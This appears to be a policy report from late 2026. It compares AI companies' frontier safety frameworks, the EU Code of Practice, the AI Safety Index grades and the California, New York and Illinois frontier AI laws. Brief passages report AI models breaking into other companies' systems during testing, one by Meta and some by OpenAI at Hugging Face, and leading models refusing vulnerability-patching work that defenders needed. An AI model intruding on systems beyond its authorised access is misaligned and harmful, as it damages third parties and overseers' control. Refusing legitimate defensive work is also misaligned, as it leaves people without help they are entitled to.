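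METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks the twelve documents for nine elements. Adding up its results by company gives nine out of nine for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and also for Meta, Microsoft and G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi). Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. The scores show only how many elements each document covers, so a weak clause counts as much as a strong one.

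Some frameworks lacked elements that the signers had specifically promised. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, and no conditions for halting deployment in those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia. By that count, eight of the twenty signers had published a framework with both elements. Magic is arguably a ninth, since its policy requires safeguards before wide release if a model fails its danger tests.

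The table compares three followers' policies with Anthropic's as it stood in May 2025. "Effective compute" is a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Element | Anthropic | Magic | G42 | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons of mass destruction; two levels of AI research ability | "Illustrative" levels for four threats, such as a non-expert making a pandemic agent | Biological threats and cyberattacks | None, by METR's count |
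| Timing of tests | At four times the effective compute, or after six months of improvements | Full tests once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench | Cheap benchmarks first, deeper tests if they cannot rule out danger | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Security of weights | Protection against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies | Stronger measures once models prove proficient at a listed threat | Four levels, the highest against thieves with state support | None, by METR's count |
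| Halting | Pause training or withdraw the model until safeguards are ready | Halt development if the full tests are not ready in time | Restrict deployment or pause development | Deploy only with effective safeguards |

The followers kept the general form, in which a dangerous ability triggers a stronger safeguard. Their most common omission, in five of the nine documents, was the commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Anthropic said it would test versions of its models without safety training and assume that attackers could fine-tune them. G42 made a similar commitment and adapted it to its market, adding that it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages.

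Anthropic committed to having a third party check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. METR credits all twelve companies with some form of accountability, but internal oversight qualifies, so the total does not show how many followers would let an outsider check their work.

Cohere's framework differs most from the leaders'. It describes controls the company already uses, such as multifactor authentication, penetration testing and strict limits on access to unreleased weights. These precautions apply whatever a model can do. The framework sets no capability thresholds, so it doesn't specify which abilities would lead Cohere to do more.

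G42 uses evaluations of leaders' models to reduce its own testing. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This lets a follower avoid most of the work of testing for as long as it stays behind and the leaders keep publishing. But a weaker general model could still be dangerous in one field, for example if its developer trained it on specialised biological data.

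Magic promised that once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it would add a full system of danger tests and planned safeguards to its policy before much further development. That threshold is now low. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, scored 48.8% on a version of the benchmark, so a competitive coding model today should pass 50% easily. METR's December 2025 list includes no revised policy from Magic. Either Magic had no model above the threshold, or it had one and did not publish what it had promised.

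### Shared authors and borrowed wording

Campos (2025) said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that his organisation, SaferAI, had co-written G42's framework. SaferAI advises governments and companies on risk management, so this is a clear case of a practice spreading through professionals.

METR offers followers a fill-in template, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. It has two stages. In the first, the developer runs inexpensive benchmarks and treats its models as safe, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if they meet all of these conditions:

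- They score below the frontier models of early 2024 on general tests.
- They score well below human experts and leading models on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any condition, the second stage begins, and the developer must run thorough tests and get a third party's approval before training a much larger model. The developer must stop frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate. An outside organisation audits its compliance every year.

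G42's framework resembles this template in its two rounds of testing and its comparisons with other companies' models, but the resemblance alone does not show that G42 used the template. The third condition addresses the weakness in G42's presumption. Magic cannot have copied its benchmark trigger from the template, because Magic's policy is several months older than a December 2024 paper that the template cites, though METR may have drawn on Magic's policy.

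Naver's schedule looks more like a copy. When the company published its framework in mid-2024, Anthropic also tested every three months and used a sixfold margin, though for a different purpose, which was to keep a buffer between its current models and the next danger threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the margin and moved to six months because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Naver's framework kept the three-month schedule, as can happen when a follower copies a document once and misses later corrections.

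Other similarities could be mistaken for copying. Magic's threshold for AI research refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Anthropic's uses nearly the same words. But Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024, after Magic had published its framework. Both companies probably took the phrase from vocabulary that safety researchers already shared.

METR later wrote a second template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. It is in the public domain and comes in English, French and Chinese, so neither language nor the work of drafting is much of an obstacle for Mistral or the three Chinese signers.

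Even among companies that published frameworks, good practice has spread slowly. SaferAI scored twelve frameworks, including G42's, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. These practices were all public already, so any company could copy them. The study also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

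### What separates publishers from non-publishers

Company size explains little about which signers published a framework. Magic, a small start-up, published one, while IBM and Samsung, two of the largest companies on the list, did not publish one for severe risks.

Country is a better predictor. Nine of the eleven American signers published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. By METR's count, none of the three Chinese signers did, in large part because of domestic rules. But signers from the same country sometimes differed. Of South Korea's two signers, Naver published a framework and Samsung did not. Of the two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, did not.

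The two Emirati signers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both have close ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, so those ties cannot explain why only G42 published a framework. G42 depended on American chips and had accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft a month before the Seoul summit, which gave it a strong reason to look trustworthy to Americans. The institute was best known for giving away its Falcon models.

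Releasing open-weight models may discourage companies more generally from publishing a framework. Of the six companies without one, all but Inflection release open-weight models. A serious framework could require such a company to withhold the models its reputation rests on. But Meta and Nvidia also release open-weight models, and both published frameworks.

Plans to reach the frontier are harder to judge from outside. Inflection signed two months after losing most of its staff to Microsoft, so it had little left for a framework to cover. That does not excuse Mistral, which kept training large general-purpose models. Magic and G42 published frameworks while still behind the frontier, and wrote them so that most of the work would begin only if they caught up.

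All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 published a safety framework, and their frameworks cover an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements. Six of the other fourteen signers published one, and theirs cover an average of 6.0. As with the White House scores, Forum membership overlaps with being a large American developer, and twenty companies are too few to separate their effects.

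### How the leaders made their promises conditional

While followers were publishing their first frameworks, the leaders were adding conditions to theirs. Anthropic's framework had included an exception based on rivals' actions from the start, in a footnote, and Williams and Freund describe how it broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

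Google DeepMind followed in February 2025. It described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Version 3.0 of the framework lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of comparable models, which is a demanding standard only if other companies' security is good. Google also recommends stronger protection for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but says the whole field must adopt that protection.

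In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from people including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

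Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026. It had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes that commitment and separates the measures the company will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The first group includes existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only in the second.

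Two promises to delay a model remain. Both depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

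Meta replaced its framework six weeks later. The first version's heading for a model at critical risk was "Stop development", while the heading in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is "Develop with Mitigations". Both versions forbid further development until Meta has adequate safeguards, but the new one no longer presents stopping as the normal response. Other parts became stricter. Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers, promised a report with each major release, and now classes a model as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous and does not give rivals' behaviour as a reason for any of the changes.

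### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

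Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to competitors. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, so reaching one did not persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And according to the research organisation RAND, no one could yet achieve the highest level of security in the scheme Anthropic used.

Williams and Freund accept much of this. They argue that if Anthropic was never going to pause, keeping the promise would have encouraged it to understate the risks, and that admitting the problem is better. They also credit Anthropic with leaving its current safeguards in place and agreeing to publish regular reports on overall risk, including from some models it uses only internally. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. Reporting that the risks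 are unacceptable would attract much less attention than pausing.

They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that would hardly have slowed it down, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of especially capable models. This is the most telling objection, because competition cannot explain why a company would avoid commitments that barely slow it down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more critical and calls on Anthropic to reverse the changes. It also finds that the updated frameworks of five developers, including all three leaders, still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

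The companies can only partly justify their changes under the Seoul text. Signers were free to revise their approach, and Anthropic explained its change in public, as the commitments require. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful.

### Whether followers can loosen the leaders' rules

On paper, a close follower can weaken the leaders' safety commitments even without behaving badly. Anthropic's first promise to delay depends on clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, which it could hardly claim with a competitor as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its second promise applies only if every competitor with such a model has strong precautions, so one close follower with weak safeguards would be enough to cancel both. OpenAI's clause could also apply to an open-weight follower that counts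 as a frontier developer, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

The leaders acted on a prediction. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen", and it named no follower whose conduct had forced the change. Fear of competition probably contributed to the rewriting, but the other reasons Anthropic gave might have been enough on their own. No leader is known to have removed a working safeguard because a follower lacked one.

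Influence in the other direction is plausible but hard to document. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. The timing of Meta's revision fits that pattern, but its new sections on loss of control must have taken time to prepare, and Meta also added reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate framework for their legal duties, which a company that wants to do only what the law requires could copy while ignoring the voluntary policy.

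Anthropic's policy also commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's new safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Since then, the leaders' conduct has not always matched the weaker wording. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model in September 2026 over safety concerns, although its framework left it room to adjust to rivals. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that month that the company had "not yet had to pause" any work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). By then, one of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access.

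## The EU Code of Practice: Mistral signed, xAI signed in part and Meta refused

The European Union has turned much of what companies promised in Seoul into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those requirements. The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code. Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused, so comparing them gives some idea of how much signing matters when all three face the same law.

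### What signers promise and what they gain

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signers fill in a standard form about each model and adopt a copyright policy. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must collect only web data they can lawfully access, respect websites' instructions to automated crawlers, and give copyright holders a way to complain.

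The remaining chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The chapter covers models and not the products that use them, so a company that sells an agent running on another firm's model generally has no duties under it.

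The chapter's requirements resemble the leaders' own frameworks. A signer must adopt a framework that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must evaluate a model before release, in most cases with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also often requires signers to use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Unlike earlier voluntary pledges, the chapter can therefore raise the standard for every signer with a model in this class when a leader develops a better test.

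The requirement to publish is much weaker. Signers must give their framework to the AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore follow the Code without a public framework.

In return, a signer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says reduces administrative work and increases legal certainty. Signers also have a joint taskforce with the AI Office on how to apply the text. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must prove by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that by August 2026 the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be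 complying with its three chapters in another way. That would make the Code the standard even for companies that rejected it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be much more than 3% of its turnover.

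On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the questions to developers of advanced models, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. The Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer.

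Virkkunen did not name the providers that had received the safety questions. She said the questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them. Neither Meta nor Mistral immediately told Euractiv whether it had received any.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarised an open letter in which three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The letter pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much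 computing power they used. The only enforcement made public by late November was these questions, and the only companies publicly identified as having received them were two leading developers.

### Who is on the list

In early August 2025, Kroet reported the first group of signers in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A later version of the European Commission's page listed 28 companies, and by September 2026 the list had fallen to 21. Eight companies were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had joined.

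The Commission gives no reason for the shorter list on either version of the page. All eight companies appear to be small, and none is known for training large models. The Commission may have removed companies that did not provide general-purpose models, or the companies may have withdrawn when they realised that the Code was not meant for them. In either case, the shorter list would not mean that serious developers were abandoning the Code.

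The table groups the remaining 21 companies by how the safety chapter probably affects them. The grouping is an estimate based on the kinds of models each company is known for, because the list does not include training figures.

| Probable effect of the safety chapter | Signers |
|---|---|
| Applies, or probably applies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Unclear | Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Domyn, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER |
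| Probably none | AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |

Apart from Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications operator, the companies in the last row are small or medium-sized. Black Forest Labs and Bria AI make image generators, and Pleias trains small language models. Firms like these take on documentation and copyright duties when they sign the full Code. Endorsing the safety chapter adds no duties for them, since it does not apply to anything they make. Counting xAI, between seven and thirteen companies have accepted safety duties that affect their work.

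Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have signed the full Code, and xAI has signed one chapter. Meta and Nvidia have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

### The reasons for signing or refusing

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It argued that the Code would hold back new products and said that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI". Kroet reported that Google had similar concerns about slowing development in Europe, but Google signed anyway. A company's decision to sign is therefore poor evidence of what it thinks of the rules.

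xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it, but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from a company trying to avoid safety work. The safety chapter has the most demanding requirements, and xAI could have left it unsigned as Meta did. But xAI already had a draft safety framework and had to meet the Act's safety duties in any case, so its signature may have added little to what it already had to do.

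Mistral was one of the first signers. It had also signed in Seoul without publishing the framework it promised there.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The best available comparison of the three is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

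Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A (4.0) to F (0), although not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades to score each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, which is a C+.

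| | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Refused | Safety chapter only | Signed in full |
| Published framework by 3 June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answered the survey | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D- |
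| Overall score | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) | 0.33 (F) |

Meta ranks above xAI, and xAI above Mistral, which is the reverse of what their decisions on the Code would suggest, even though signing it is one of the indicators and so counts in Mistral's favour.

The Index measures disclosure better than conduct. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Mistral's F for risk assessment means that reviewers found little or nothing to assess, but the company may have run tests it did not publish.

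The publisher's views also affect the scores. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have excellent safety practices and still reject that position. These two indicators cannot explain Mistral's last place, since it also failed the other five domains, but they are a reason not to give small differences in score much weight. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

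### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes in rank look larger than they were because Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D in the winter edition. Meta's grade rose only to a D+, while xAI's fell to an F.

Reviewers credited Meta for running more internal and external evaluations and for including catastrophic risks in its rewards for people who report flaws. They also credited its revised framework for describing possible threats in more detail, and Meta calls the new version more rigorous. The reviewers were less satisfied with the framework's treatment of chemical and biological risks. They also complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds and gave its board no power over decisions to release a model. They lowered its governance grade because of evidence that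 it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent.

xAI did badly on both its tests and its products. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Its framework named no one with the authority to act when a model passed a threshold, so reviewers considered the thresholds effectively non-binding. They also cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

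xAI's grade may have fallen partly because the Index changed and the company disclosed less. The summer edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, on which the Grok reports would count heavily. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Its survey response had counted in its favour in an earlier edition, and without a new one reviewers had less evidence. xAI is not known to have explained the lower grade.

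### Whether the law or the signature made a difference

The Index's evidence ends two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the grades don't measure the effects of enforcement, though they could reflect companies' preparation for it. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties took effect, and Meta replaced its own four months before enforcement began.

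Mistral faced the same European deadlines and published no framework. One possible reason for the difference is that California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, while the EU accepts a confidential one. That would explain why Meta and xAI, two American companies with different attitudes to the Code, both have public frameworks and Mistral, a French company that signed all of it, does not. But Meta and xAI had published their first versions by February 2025, before either set of duties applied, so the laws can explain only the later revisions. There is no good evidence in any of the three cases that signing the Code changed what the company did.

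The companies also differ in resources. Meta can pay for a large safety team out of its advertising revenue, whereas Mistral is much smaller. But money does not explain xAI's position, and a basic framework costs little to write.

### What Mistral has published since June

Mistral's main release since the Index is Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware, they would reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Large 4 therefore probably falls under the safety chapter, although only Mistral knows exactly how much computation the training used.

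Mistral did arrange some outside testing. It announced that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would attack a version of the model with less moderation and greater cyber abilities before the weights came out. This is more than one would expect from a company graded F for risk assessment, and many followers with published frameworks have never shown that they do it. But Mistral kept training the model during the same three weeks, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone who tested only the preview had examined a noticeably weaker model than the public received. Stanciuc reports that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises, and that their requests included more control over how long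 the model thinks.

Mistral presents the lack of some of the leaders' safeguards as an advantage. At the preview, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then patching real software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that such refusals obstruct people who defend computer systems, and that open weights let organisations do this work under their own policies.

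There is a real case for open models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work, so it switched to an open model from Z.ai. Nolan (2026) recounts the episode in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* and adds that customers in regulated industries worry about losing access to closed models. In June, an American export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". That also means Mistral can't cut off attackers or withdraw the model if someone discovers a serious danger. In this case, leaders' refusals have given a follower a commercial reason to do less on safety.

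In August 2026 Mistral also released Shieldstral, a small open safety model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral, un système de contrôle de sécurité* reports that it matches or beats comparable models up to seven times its size. Shieldstral helps customers moderate content, but it doesn't replace deciding which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

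Mistral is not known to have published a safety framework since June. It may have a confidential one, since the Code requires it to give the AI Office a framework. It must also give the office a report on the dangers of any model with systemic risk before releasing that model. The AI Office can check whether Mistral met these requirements for Large 4, but customers and rival developers cannot.

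## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: which followers the thresholds reach

California requires the largest AI developers to publish the kind of framework that Mistral can keep confidential under European rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed close copies. All three laws turn practices that the leaders began voluntarily into legal duties. Each law sets thresholds for computing power and revenue, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies currently meet both.

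### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

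Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

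Only large frontier developers have to do what the leaders were already doing:

- They must publish a framework on ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. They must follow it, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
- Their transparency reports must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
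- They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evading control.

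The law sets no minimum safety standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage these risks. But a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, which gives it a reason to promise little.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, while the European maximum is at least €15 million. California's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state cannot use it to fine a smaller frontier developer, even for failing to report an incident, although a safety employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

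According to the committee, legislators responded to opposition by raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

### The New York and Illinois versions

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
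|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework and risk summaries from large developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
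| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three laws, argues that together they amount to a national standard because developers offer their most advanced models nationwide. Some differences in wording could still matter. Under California's law, a large developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" each topic, while under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" nearly the same list.

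The audit is the biggest difference. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own framework. As with the White House accord's audits, a company with an undemanding framework could still pass, but other developers will be able to read the published findings.

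### Three companies and two thresholds

Suppose a phone maker with annual revenue of $20 billion starts training its first large model and plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts the computing power a company intends to use, so the phone maker becomes a frontier developer when training starts. Its revenue immediately makes it a large frontier developer, even if it has never sold an AI product. It then needs a public framework, with no grace period to write one. Samsung, which signed the Seoul commitments but has no framework for severe risks, would be in this position if it trained a model of that size. A small subsidiary of a large group would also qualify as large, because affiliates' revenue counts. xAI, for instance, has to include SpaceX's.

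A start-up that has raised $5 billion, has revenue of $200 million and trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment does not count as revenue. It must publish the basic transparency report and report critical incidents. It does not have to publish a framework or any test results, even if its model is as dangerous as a leader's. If its revenue passes $500 million in the spring of 2027, the duties of a large developer start in January 2028.

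The statute is less clear about an agent company that fine-tunes another firm's model. If the original developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the agent company adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the result appears to be a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On that reading, no company is responsible for the model even though the statute covers it.

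A court could instead attribute the original run to the company that did the fine-tuning, because the definition of a frontier model includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. Under that reading, any business that made a small adjustment to a leader's largest model would become a frontier developer, even though the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The first reading is therefore more likely to be right, and it leaves nearly all agent companies outside the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

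### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

A computing threshold works best if the most capable models also take the most computation to train, but Anthropic's figures for 2026 cast doubt on whether they do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its chief architect, disclosed in early December that most Claude models released during the year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had often overestimated the computing power used.

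Anthropic accepts that SB 53 applies to it. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, but the main duties apply only to its frontier models. California may therefore not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude models. If so, Anthropic's system cards for those models are still voluntary. However, McCandlish's figures may not match the legal count. 机器之心 describes them as the computation for a single training run, whereas the statute also counts any earlier run that a model builds on.

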